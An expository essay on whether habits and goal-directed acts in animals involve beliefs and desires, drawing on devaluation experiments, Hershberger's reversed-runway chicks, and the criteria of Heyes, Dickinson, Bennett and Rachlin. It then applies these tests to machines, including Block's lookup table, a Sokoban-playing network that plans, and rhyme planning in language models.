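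Miller, Ludvig and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulation in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. Act A is rewarded half the time and act B never is, and after 1,000 trials the reward rates swap. The goal-directed system soon values B more, but the habit system continues to favour A until the animal has chosen B consistently for some time. Their model also reproduces how overtrained acts persist when the outcome loses its value or no longer depends on the act.

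On this view, the model-free learner belongs with the model-based one because both choose actions by expected value. *Re-aligning models* adds evidence from the brain. Studies of brain damage and brain recordings separate habits from goal-directed actions fairly cleanly, but signals of model-free and model-based learning overlap, mostly in regions needed for goal-directed action.

That argument depends partly on what "goal-directed" means. By the devaluation test, a learner that keeps pressing a lever for devalued sucrose is not goal-directed, whatever part of the brain it uses. The substantive disagreement is about whether a learner still stores the value of a well-practised act's past results. Rats' persistence can't settle that, because they would keep pressing whether they had stored a value or only a link between stimulus and response.

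People normally repeat an act more often when it brings more reward, but an experiment can instead vary how often they perform it while keeping the reward the same. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, after reviewers had accepted their plan in advance. Acts that people had performed more often became stronger habits, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a signal for unexpected movements in mice. Together, the two studies are good evidence that some habits grow by repetition, but they don't rule out that animals sometimes act on stored values.

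### What each learner expects

The best reason to call a stored value an expectation is that it can be wrong. A value of 1 for pressing is too high if pressing now brings sucrose worth −1, and the next taste will begin to correct it. Thorndike's link has no correct strength, because every satisfying result strengthens it further, however predictable. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes a cue in TD learning as gaining a "scalar expectation" of the reward, meaning an expectation of an amount.

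However, a number corrected by error is not necessarily an expectation of consequences. Miller and colleagues' habit strength also moves towards what actually happens by a fraction of the difference, but it comes to match how often the animal performs the act. One could call it an expectation about the animal's own behaviour, but it includes nothing about what follows. A stored value, unlike a habit strength, is a value expectation because it concerns what follows the act.

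A stored value doesn't specify what will happen, and, as in the chaining model, it combines how likely the outcome is with how good it was. A belief has to guide action together with what the agent wants, but a stored value already includes that desire. The model-free learner therefore has neither an outcome expectation nor a belief.

The successor learner has an outcome expectation, since it stores how often sucrose will follow and combines this with what sucrose is worth now. But its knowledge is compressed, so if γ is 0.5, an entry of 0.5 could mean that sucrose is certain to come one step later or that it has a 50% chance of coming immediately. The learner can also represent the white box as empty and still expect sucrose from the lever that leads there.

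The model-based learner comes closest to having beliefs, because each step it has stored can be true or false and it can combine steps that it learned separately. Acting to find something out would be a further sign of belief. In an example from *Re-aligning models*, reward lies in either the left or the right arm of a maze, and a coloured cue at the bottom shows which. A learner that represents its own uncertainty goes down to look at the cue before choosing an arm, whereas one that doesn't goes straight to an arm and is wrong half the time. With enough training, though, a model-free learner could also come to visit the cue first, because doing so would have led to reward before. The detour would therefore be evidence against a stored value only if the learner had never been rewarded for making it.

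## When an animal may be said to believe and want

Suppose a rat learns that a lever opens a door, learns separately that the box behind the door holds sucrose, and then presses the lever. It acts as if it had a belief about the lever and a desire for sucrose. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what more is needed for it really to have them. Some hold that beliefs and desires are a particular kind of cause inside the animal, and that only experiments that detect those causes justify using the words. Others hold that the words describe a pattern in what the animal does, whatever produces it. An S-R link is a rival to belief as an explanation of the lever press on the first view, but on the second, S-R links might be the mechanism that produces the pattern we call believing.

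### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson defended the causal view in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). They argued that belief and desire explain an animal's act only if the act depends on both the animal's knowledge of the link between the act and its outcome (the belief criterion) and its representation of the outcome as a goal (the desire criterion). If a rat believes that pressing a lever brings sucrose and wants sucrose, pressing is rational. Heyes and Dickinson wanted evidence that this belief and desire together actually cause the rat to press.

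The criteria apply to acts rather than to whole animals, so the same rat might press a lever because of what it believes and approach a light for some other reason. An experimenter can test for belief by changing what the act produces and seeing whether the animal changes what it does. The test for desire is similar, except that the act still produces the same outcome and the experimenter changes how good that outcome is. Many rats passed the test for desire in the devaluation experiments.

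Heyes and Dickinson used an experiment on chicks to argue that an animal walking up to food does not obviously pass both tests, even though it seems to. They questioned the assumption that a hungry chick walks to its food cup because it wants the food and knows that walking there is the way to get it.

### Chicks in a reversed runway

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, describes his doctoral work from more than twenty years earlier. He raised forty chicks in small cages, where they had little chance to practise walking to things they could see. When they were four days old, he taught them to eat from a cup in a long, narrow alley. Photocells then tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick.

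For twenty of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. If a chick started 7.6 centimetres from the cup and walked 5 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 10 centimetres and the gap grew to 12.6. If the chick walked 7.6 centimetres away, the cup followed and caught up with it. For the other twenty, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so approaching it worked but took more walking. In half of each group the cup moved by itself, and in the other half everything the chick could see moved with it.

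Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food. The chicks that could reach it by approaching did so on 94 per cent of trials when all their surroundings moved and 99 per cent when only the cup moved. For the chicks in the reversed runway, the figures were 22 and 35 per cent. Some of these chicks ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell, so they weren't weak or indifferent to food. On the last day Hershberger switched the motor off, and nearly all the chicks walked straight to the cup.

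If a chick approached the cup because it believed that approaching would get it food, a hundred trials should have been enough to change that belief. Most of the chicks kept approaching and driving the cup away, so their approach does not meet the criterion for belief.

A piece of glitter tape on the wall marked where chick and cup would meet. When only the cup moved, the chicks did at first learn to walk to the tape, turn round and eat. Later they began to turn too early, and then chased the cup away again. One chick whose whole surroundings moved did much better, succeeding on 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped with its head up until the tape was directly in front of it, then lowered its head to eat. But if it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup like the others. This chick's sidestepping may have depended on what the movement achieved, even though its approach to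 the cup did not.

Hershberger still attributed intentions to the chicks. He followed William Powers, who thought that organisms act to bring their perceptions into line with what they intend to perceive, much as a thermostat brings a room to the set temperature. On this account, the chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and its legs work automatically to reduce the difference between that sight and what it sees now. In the reversed runway, the same correction increases the difference. The chick selects a goal but cannot select the movements that would reach it. Heyes and Dickinson also require an animal to represent what its movements lead to, which the chick doesn't do.

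The criteria also give a sensible result when people fail in similar ways. A driver backing up with a trailer may keep turning the wheel the wrong way while knowing which way it should go. His wrong turns don't depend on that knowledge, and we credit him with it because of other things he does, such as explaining the rule to his passenger. The chicks' approach to the cup provided no such independent evidence.

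### Finding out what food is worth

The desire criterion can also give surprising results. Rats that have been ill after sucrose sometimes have to taste it again before they press less for it, and this incentive learning also matters when hunger changes. In Balleine's 1992 experiments, rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry and were then tested when no longer hungry, with the lever delivering no food. They pressed about as much as hungry rats did, unless they had previously eaten that food while well fed. Rats that had learned to press while well fed pressed more when hungry only if they had already eaten the food while hungry.

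If hunger simply drove the rat to press, or raised the value of food directly as in MacCorquodale and Meehl's formula, pressing should have changed as soon as the hunger did. Instead, the rat seems to learn how good a food is in each condition and to press according to what it has learned. This is evidence that the act depends on how the rat evaluates the outcome, as the desire criterion requires. (When experimenters let a rat eat its fill of one food just before a test, the rat learns how little it now likes that food while it is eating.)

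Incentive learning also makes it easy to miss a desire that is there. Dickinson and Dawson found that shifting rats from hunger to thirst changes what they do, provided that they have already consumed sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, imagine a researcher who makes hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting this to change how much they want sucrose solution. If the rats go on working for it as before, the researcher might conclude that they weren't working for it as a goal, when in fact the shift to thirst hadn't changed their desire for it.

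### Bennett's rule

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett also thought that attributing beliefs requires discipline, but he based it on the range of situations in which an animal acts. He began with the problem that one can explain almost any act by inventing a belief and a desire to fit. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) writes that an animal might climb a tree because it wants to get warm and thinks there is a fire up there, or because it wants food and thinks the treetop is edible. One can't use explanations like these to predict anything.

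He proposed to limit them by tying beliefs to what the animal can sense and by assuming that its desires stay fairly constant, changing quickly only when something visible changes them, as when a hungry animal gorges itself. Observers can then use one episode to check what they said about another. Balleine's rats show that even this requires care. Whether a well-fed rat still wanted the food it was working for depended on what it had learned about that food, so an observer could not tell just from seeing that it had eaten well.

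Bennett's account centers on a rule about which beliefs an observer may attribute to an animal. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so we have no reason to say that the creature thinks it will get food.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, describes an animal that gives an alarm call whenever it sees a black patch near the middle of a clear sky. An S-R link from the patch to the call would explain this. If we then find that the animal gives the same call to dozens of other kinds of stimulus, the occasions might still share a hidden stimulus, such as a faint smell. But if all they share is that each gives the animal evidence of a nearby predator, we need the idea of a predator to describe them together. Bennett thinks this entitles us to use the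 same idea in describing the animal, and to say that it believes a predator is near.

Bennett also had to allow for mistakes, since an animal may call when no predator is there. He therefore counts a false alarm as part of the pattern if the situation resembles, in ways that matter to the animal's senses, others in which there was a predator.

The rule also applies to the lever experiments. Nausea after sucrose and a stomach full of sucrose are very different conditions, but either can make a rat work less for sucrose without making it work less for another food. The simplest thing they have in common is that the rat now wants sucrose less. Bennett's reason for talking about predators would therefore also be a reason for talking about a desire for sucrose.

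Bennett assumes that physiology could explain every movement an animal makes, and asks what explanations by belief and desire would add. He does not claim that beliefs cause behaviour in the way that events in nerves do. Suppose a predator threatens an animal. Someone who knows what the animal thinks and wants may be able to predict that it will do something that improves its chance of escape, without knowing whether it will climb, swim or lie still. A physiologist with nearly perfect knowledge of its brain might predict that it will move towards a tree and make climbing movements, but not whether it will hold on tightly enough to save itself. The two predictions group events differently, and Bennett thinks an explanation that picks out the escape is just as respectable as one that picks out the movements.

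### Dennett and Rachlin

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we take the "intentional stance" towards an animal. We assume that the animal is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. If the predictions keep succeeding, we are justified in describing the animal as having those beliefs and wants.

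Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, compares this proposal with the ethologist Donald Griffin's view that animals really had conscious thoughts that caused their behaviour. She takes Dennett to be offering a useful description that other scientists can later explain by inner causes. She objects that neither explains how to recognise behaviour that does *not* deserve such a description. People readily attribute intentions to triangles and circles moving in a film, so a description that comes naturally may still be wrong.

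*No Intentions in the Brain* interprets Dennett differently, as identifying a mental state with a pattern and thinking that the pattern itself has effects. It also quotes a critic who had no idea which visible pattern of bodily movements could constitute believing that Clinton is President. This objection is good if the pattern has to be visible in a few movements, but weaker if the pattern includes what a person would say, read and vote for over several years.

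Howard Rachlin gave the view its most thorough behaviourist form, notably in *Behavior and Mind* (1994). He used mental words for long patterns of behaviour. On his account, a rat's expectation of sucrose is a pattern of acts over time, not any single press of the lever. The rat goes to the lever when it is hungry, looks in the food tray after pressing, searches when the tray is empty, and leaves the lever alone when it no longer likes sucrose. Rachlin agreed that some mechanism inside the rat must make this pattern possible, but he thought the mechanism was not the expectation.

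*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* defends the related position that behaviour and its context are enough to define a mental state. It argues that we can judge another organism's motives only from what it does and what happens before and after. Those are our only evidence of a motive, but that doesn't settle what a motive is. A doctor may diagnose an infection from symptoms alone, but the infection is still distinct from the symptoms.

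If an expectation is a pattern of behaviour, an animal with expectations could in principle consist of an S-R mechanism. Hull's chain of anticipatory responses would qualify if it made the rat behave in all the right ways, and so would a large enough set of links of the kind Suppes described. It would then be no objection that the animal contains "only" S-R links. But this does not help Thorndike's or Guthrie's theory, because a bare link produces the wrong pattern of behaviour once the sucrose is spoiled.

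### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff criticised Heyes and Dickinson's criteria in 1995 because they thought these were the wrong tests for animals' states of mind. *Book review of Allen & Bekoff (1997) on Cognitive Ethology* (Dittrich, 1998) describes their view that these states are as real as animals' kidneys and evolved in the same way.

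One of their objections was that no experiment can test a single belief in isolation. If an animal fails to act as predicted, we can always suppose that it had some other belief or desire we hadn't considered. Heyes and Dickinson replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that their own example of the thirsty rats shows how a test can wrongly suggest that a desire is missing. They worried more about crediting animals with beliefs and desires they don't have, because people explain behaviour this way so readily that they could do it for a sunflower turning towards the sun. They argued that unless someone can say when such an explanation would be unacceptable, there is no reason to take it seriously as an account of what goes on inside an animal.

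Allen and Bekoff also thought that the criteria took too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. A runway where food moves away from a chick is certainly an unnatural setting. Heyes and Dickinson answered that unnatural settings are necessary. Evolution tends to make behaviour suit an animal's normal surroundings whether or not the animal knows anything about the behaviour's consequences, so in those surroundings a mechanical response and a reasoned act can look the same. To distinguish them, experimenters have to create a setting where the usual act no longer works.

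### Food that comes only if the bird holds back

The most detailed part of the exchange concerned omission schedules, in which food comes only if the animal does *not* make a certain response. For example, a pigeon comes to peck at a light that regularly precedes food. The experimenter then cancels the food whenever the pigeon pecks.

Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal might keep responding in such cases because it still believes that responding works. Hershberger's chicks got food on about 30 per cent of their trials. Perhaps that was often enough to preserve the belief, since many animals persist at things that succeed only some of the time.

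Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a single pigeon over forty trials. At first it pecked steadily and got no food. Its pecking died away, and the food came back. Then it began pecking again, and the cycle repeated. They report that such cycles can often go on indefinitely.

The timing of the pecks matters more than the overall rate of success. If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, every peck would be evidence against that belief, and the food that came when it held back would be evidence that holding back was better. Yet this food started the pecking again.

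A learned connection between light and food can explain the cycle. Suppose the connection's strength follows Rescorla and Wagner's equation with a learning rate of 0.3, and the pigeon pecks whenever the strength is above 0.5. If the strength starts at 1, two trials of pecking without food reduce it to 0.7 and then 0.49. On the next trial the pigeon doesn't peck and gets food, which raises the strength to 0.64, so it pecks again on the trial after that. Real cycles are longer and less regular, but the cause is the same. The pigeon resumes pecking because food has followed the light, and the calculation includes nothing about the effect of pecking.

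Newly hatched chicks provide further evidence that this kind of approach doesn't require a learned belief about its results. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks throughout their rearing. The birds never had the chance to approach food or water and take it themselves, so they could not have learned from experience that approaching food was a way to get it. They still approached a lighted key that signalled food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it, but did not do so when the key signalled sand.

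Allen and Bekoff could also reply that an animal's inner state might be *about* something even if it doesn't lead to rational action. A pigeon that pecks a light might really expect food and still peck for no good reason. They mentioned the "search image" that helps a predator notice a certain kind of prey, and the "cognitive map" by which a bee may find its way. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that such states might affect behaviour, but asked how anyone could know that a state is about something for the animal itself if the animal never does anything that makes sense given that state.

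Specific transfer suggests that behaviour can show which outcome an animal's inner state concerns, even when the behaviour is not rational. A rat that hears a sound previously paired with pellets favours the lever that earns pellets, even when it is already full of them. This is not a rational way for the rat to get what it wants now, but its choice still shows which food the sound brings to mind. The inner state may, however, be only an association and not a belief.

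### What exactly a dog believes

Some philosophers, including Dennett, have objected that we cannot specify an animal's beliefs precisely enough for science. If we say that a dog believes a squirrel ran up the tree, our understanding of the word "squirrel" includes knowledge that the dog lacks, such as that squirrels are related to rats.

Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, replies that this calls for more experiments. Finding out what dogs can and can't tell apart would let us describe the dog's belief at greater length and cancel whatever the word "squirrel" wrongly suggests.

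Allen also denies that scientists must define a mental term strictly before they can use it. Chemists investigated gold by its colour, density and hardness long before they understood atoms, and if they had defined gold by those properties, they might have excluded real gold or included something else. Allen concedes that Heyes had a point in asking philosophers for more guidance about experiments, though he thinks she was too hard on Dennett, who had suggested some. His argument is an objection to treating Heyes and Dickinson's criteria as a final definition of belief and desire, but not to using them as tests in the meantime.

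### Morgan's canon

Many psychologists would settle doubtful cases with a principle from Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British founder of comparative psychology. Morgan held that we should never explain an act by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by a lower one. *Morgan's Canon* traces the most quoted wording of this principle to his *Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. In practice, people often take it to mean that we should prefer association whenever it can explain the behaviour.

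In 1990 Bennett thought that without this canon, the study of animal minds would be too undisciplined to be worth doing. A year later he concluded that "no deep truth underlies it". If two explanations predict different behaviour, he argued, we should find out which prediction is right. The canon may still be useful advice about which to expect, but only because most minds on this planet happen to be fairly simple.

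Two explanations can also predict the same behaviour. In Bennett's example, one hypothesis is that an animal has the concepts of one, two and three. The other is that it also has the concept of four, but an obstacle prevents it from using that concept except to compare groups of four with other groups. We should normally prefer the first hypothesis, because the second adds a concept and an obstacle without a reason for either. The same preference for simplicity would apply in chemistry. It could instead favour the second hypothesis if the best theory of how the animal grasped one, two and three implied that it grasped four as well.

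Heyes (2011), in *Simple Minds*, reaches a similar conclusion from learning theory. She complains that many researchers who study clever animals never consider association, and she uses an experiment on six chimpanzees to show what they may be missing. Each chimpanzee chose between tokens of two colours. One colour earned a piece of banana for the chooser alone, and the other earned a piece each for the chooser and a partner next door. The choosers favoured the colour that fed both, and the experimenters concluded that the choosers were sensitive to their partners' needs.

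The banana came wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. Heyes points out that a chimpanzee would hear rustling just before it ate, so the sound could become rewarding in itself. A token that fed both animals produced rustling twice instead of once. This would also explain why the choosers had no preference when the next enclosure was empty. On this account, the chimpanzees needn't have known or cared whether their partners ate.

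Heyes says that the associative explanation deserves a test, not that it should be accepted because it is lower. The experimenters could wrap the partner's banana silently, or play the rustling without feeding the partner. The chimpanzee should then choose the option that rustles if it likes the noise, or the one that feeds its partner if it wants its partner to eat.

An associative explanation often assumes a simpler process, but it may not be simpler overall. Heyes notes that researchers have found associative learning in every major group of animals where they have looked for it, which makes it a serious candidate in any new case. But an explanation that uses a simple process may need many other assumptions. Lind's associative account of planning in ravens, for instance, depended on the value that objects had acquired over a particular course of training.

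Neal Miller's argument about thirst applies here. If an animal responds in many ways to many kinds of evidence of a predator, a theory that puts one inner state between the evidence and the responses needs fewer links than a theory without it. That state could be general alarm rather than a belief, since alarm would save just as many links.

### Different verdicts on the same animal

Bennett would disagree with Heyes and Dickinson about an animal that gives an alarm call. Bennett's rule allows us to say that the animal believes a predator is near, because that is what the many occasions on which it calls have in common, even if the call itself never varies. He thinks this belief must go with another, that calling will help to keep the animal's companions safe, but the variety of occasions can justify attributing both. Heyes and Dickinson would ask whether the calling depends on what it achieves.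 If the animal went on calling after experimenters had arranged for the call to do nothing, or to attract predators, they would deny that belief and desire explained it.

Heyes and Dickinson would also disagree with Bennett about some lever-pressing rats, but here Bennett would be the more cautious. After a food was devalued, these rats pushed a single lever less in the direction that had produced it, which meets nearly all of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. But the rats had learned this in only one box with one lever. By Bennett's standard, the case for belief would be weaker until they had been tested in other situations.

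When an overtrained rat keeps pressing for spoiled pellets, it is unclear how much of its behaviour to consider in deciding what it believes and wants. By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, this pressing does not come from a desire for pellets, even if the same rat's pressing did a few weeks earlier. Someone who follows Rachlin would look at a longer stretch of the rat's life, in which it also refuses the pellets when they are offered and presses less once pressing produces them again. Over weeks, the rat looks like an animal that expects pellets and adjusts slowly, though over ten minutes it seems to expect nothing. Rachlin's approach therefore needs a way to choose the stretch, a problem Heyes and Dickinson avoid by judging each act separately.

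Bennett would probably agree with Heyes and Dickinson that Hershberger's chicks have no belief about getting food. He could treat the chase as a mistake, since the reversed runway looks like an ordinary place where approaching food brings it nearer. But his rule favours the simpler description that, in both kinds of runway, the chicks make whatever movements would normally cause the image of the cup to grow.

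Some philosophers would still say that the chick acts for a reason. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, illustrates their view with Ashwin, who buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. His reason might be that she likes lilies, or that she likes being given flowers of any kind. Some philosophers think his reason depends on what he believes. Others, including Ruth Millikan, think it depends on the conditions under which the mechanism that produced his act normally succeeds. By that standard, the chick approaches the cup *because* approaching food brings it nearer, since this is why such behaviour fed earlier chicks. In the reversed runway, the chick acts on this reason even though it is false.

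Butterfill thinks that both groups are right, but about different acts. On his view, people sometimes act because they are aware of a reason, while infants, dogs and rats act reasonably without ever considering why. If he is correct, the question of whether a rat acts for a reason is ambiguous, and a rat could act for a reason in Millikan's sense without having any thoughts about reasons. Finding out whether the rat knows what its act produces would still require Heyes and Dickinson's tests.

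The hardest case is a learner of Suppes's kind that has only S-R links and has trained on every combination of circumstances it will ever meet. It behaves exactly as if it expected sucrose, so Rachlin would have no reason to deny that it does. Heyes and Dickinson would deny it if they knew how the learner had been trained, because its pressing depends on links to the lever and not on knowledge of what the lever does. They could support this denial by experiment only if they found a combination missing from its training.

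## What the same tests show about machines

Researchers have difficulty finding a combination of circumstances that was missing from an animal's training, because nobody knows everything the animal has learned. Engineers can sometimes read a machine's whole program, and even when they can't understand it, they can record and change every number inside it.

### A robot and a table of answers

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes an imaginary robot that rolls forward, sweeps a camera across the scene and fires a laser wherever the picture is blue enough. Anyone watching would say its goal is to destroy blue things. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot fires through the hologram and never at the projector, however many times it enters the room. If someone fits its camera with a lens that makes yellow look blue, it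 fires at yellow things and not at the lens.

The robot has one stimulus-response link, from blue pixels to firing, and its program includes nothing about what the shot achieves. Alexander calls it a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If anyone had the goal of removing blue, it was the people who built the robot. Even if they added a module with human-level understanding of holograms, the robot would keep firing, because the firing program doesn't use the module's output.

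Like Hershberger's runway for chicks, the hologram separates an act from its usual result. But failing such a test doesn't prove that a machine has no goal. One reader of Alexander's post proposed a second robot that does have a goal. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, aims to reduce the number of blue ones, and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. This robot would also fire at the hologram for ever, because nothing can correct its prediction.

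An engineer could tell the two robots apart by setting the second one's dislike of blue to zero. It would then stop firing, even though its camera still registered blue. The first robot has no such quantity to change. But someone who could only watch the robots in the hologram room would see no difference between them.

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that no unusual situation would expose. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from one of them.

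Suppose the person says that pressing a lever used to bring sugar, that sugar has since made Aunt Bertha sick, and that the lever is back. The machine will sensibly answer that Aunt Bertha would leave the lever alone, because a programmer thought of that case. It therefore passes a verbal version of the spoiled-sucrose test, but the programmer did the reasoning about sickness. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He extends the example to a robot, because its senses could have a limited number of distinct signals. The programmers could then, in principle, list every series of signals and a suitable movement for each.

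Block claimed only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour are too poor to count as intelligence. One of his examples is a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but only copies each one's moves against the other. Block allowed that Martians might reason by very different methods than ours and still be intelligent, as might a machine whose makers had given it general ways of learning and solving problems.

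Block's table would be too large for anyone to build. If a person could say any of 1,000 things at each turn, a conversation with twenty such turns would have 1,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>60</sup>, versions. A real machine that responds sensibly to many situations its makers never listed must therefore do more than look up stored answers. Block's example is a good objection to defining a goal as a pattern of behaviour, as Rachlin did, but a much weaker reason to doubt a particular machine that keeps passing new tests.

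### Planned moves in a box-pushing game

Most current AI systems are neural networks, in which many numbers, called weights, determine what output each input produces. A training procedure adjusts these weights little by little, without anyone choosing them by hand, and investigators then have to find out what the trained network does.

Training is model-free if it relies on rewards and gives the network no explicit model of what leads to what. A network trained this way does not have to resemble the model-free learner at the lever, which stored only a value for each act. If the network has memory, and predicting where a move leads would earn more reward, training can strengthen weights that make such predictions, even though nobody designed the network to do so. Knowing how the weights were trained is therefore not enough to determine what they compute.

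Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such predictions in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The network had learned from 250 million moves. Each of its three layers kept a memory of 32 numbers for every square and updated it three times before each move. Researchers already knew that networks of this type play better with extra time, but complicated rules of thumb might produce the same benefit.

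Bush and colleagues counted a system as a planner only if it forms possible series of future moves, evaluates them by predicting their results, and lets these plans influence what it does. They guessed that the network's plans would consist of two kinds of information about individual squares. The first was whether the player would later step onto a square, and from which direction. The second was whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction.

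To look for this information, they trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading an answer from a network's internal numbers. A probe gives each possible answer *k* a score,

score(*k*) = *w<sub>k</sub>* · *g*,

where *g* is the list of 32 numbers that a layer holds for the square and *w<sub>k</sub>* is a list of 32 weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The formula multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, and the highest score wins. There are five answers (up, down, left, right and never), so a probe has only 160 weights. On 1,000 new games, the probes predicted the later moves far better than similar probes that had only the board to work from. The network's memory therefore made information about future moves available in a form that the board did not.

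When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In their examples, the paths grew from the boxes and the targets at the same time, and some changed when a route turned out to be blocked. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, though the examples are only illustrations. In another 1,000 games, the experimenters made the player stand still for the first five moves, which gave the network fifteen extra updates. During those updates, the probes' predictions of what the network would later do became more accurate, as expected if it was still working out a plan.

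A probe can also find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tried changing the plans. They built levels with a short solution, which the network normally chose, and a longer one. They then added a probe's weights to the network's memory of a square:

new *g* = *g* + *w<sub>k</sub>*.

In half the levels the player had two routes for walking to the boxes, one shorter than the other, and in the other half it had two such routes for pushing a box. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the network was using this information to plan, it should have switched to the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network solved by the long route, with results for random weights of similar size for comparison.

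| Layer altered | Longer walk, probe's weights | Longer walk, random weights | Longer push, probe's weights | Longer push, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

Random weights sometimes diverted the network too, and their effect varied greatly from one set to another. But the probes' weights worked much more often in nearly every comparison. The experimenters had altered the memory of squares that the player hadn't reached yet, so they weren't simply dictating its next move. In the examples they give, the arrows a few moves later follow the longer route.

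Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the network throughout the first 50 million moves of training. Standing still for five moves helped the network solve more puzzles only once the probes could read its future moves well. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the network used the extra time to plan.

These results are good evidence for something like Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion, since the network's moves depend on information about where those moves will take the boxes. The network also adjusted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared. The results don't test the desire criterion, because nobody changed how much a covered target was worth. The network might assign a value to the result of its moves that could change, or training might have permanently fixed its search on covering targets.

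The network's memory was also laid out like the game board, which may have made this kind of planning unusually easy to learn and detect. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in another game and in another type of network, but leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. It writes one word at a time, but in 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported evidence that one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, prepared for words further ahead when writing verse. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the example. After a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A pattern of activity that represented "rabbit" was already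 present before the model wrote that line. When Lindsey and colleagues altered such patterns, they changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that finding a representation of a future word inside a model isn't enough to show planning. A probe could predict many future outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting in twos requires no plan. They therefore set two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of the word causes the model to write it later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the planned word will fit. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, but this is not backward planning, since the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

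The tests covered five models from the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. In one task, "Someone who handles financial records is" has to continue with "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Removing the activity that represented the planned word made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying that activity by five made it more likely. When writing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

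Other results from 2026 are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026), which also distinguishes a forward and a backward part, reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break. Within the Qwen-3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model tested showed a clear sign of planning there. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, such probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

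*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to change the rhyme in smaller open models by altering their activity at the line break. Across 8,640 lines, this had no detectable effect on which rhyme the models wrote, although the same alterations did change it when applied at the rhyming word. The models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it, or they may plan in a form that the method can't detect. The paper therefore concludes that the earlier finding was "not recovered" rather than refuted. It estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the models it tested, so planning may also appear only in larger models.

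The evidence that models plan rhymes is therefore good for one large model and unsettled for small ones. Even in the large model, the activity for "rabbit" concerns what the model is about to write, not what will happen as a result, so it is more like an intention than an expectation of consequences. The Sokoban network's information about where boxes will go is closer to an expectation.

### What an agent needs in order to reach many goals

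Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts the results of its actions, whatever its design or training.

The proof assumes that the agent's world has a finite number of states and that the agent can see exactly which one it is in. The agent has at least two acts to choose from and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an act leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a series of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such series. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the fraction by which it may fall short.

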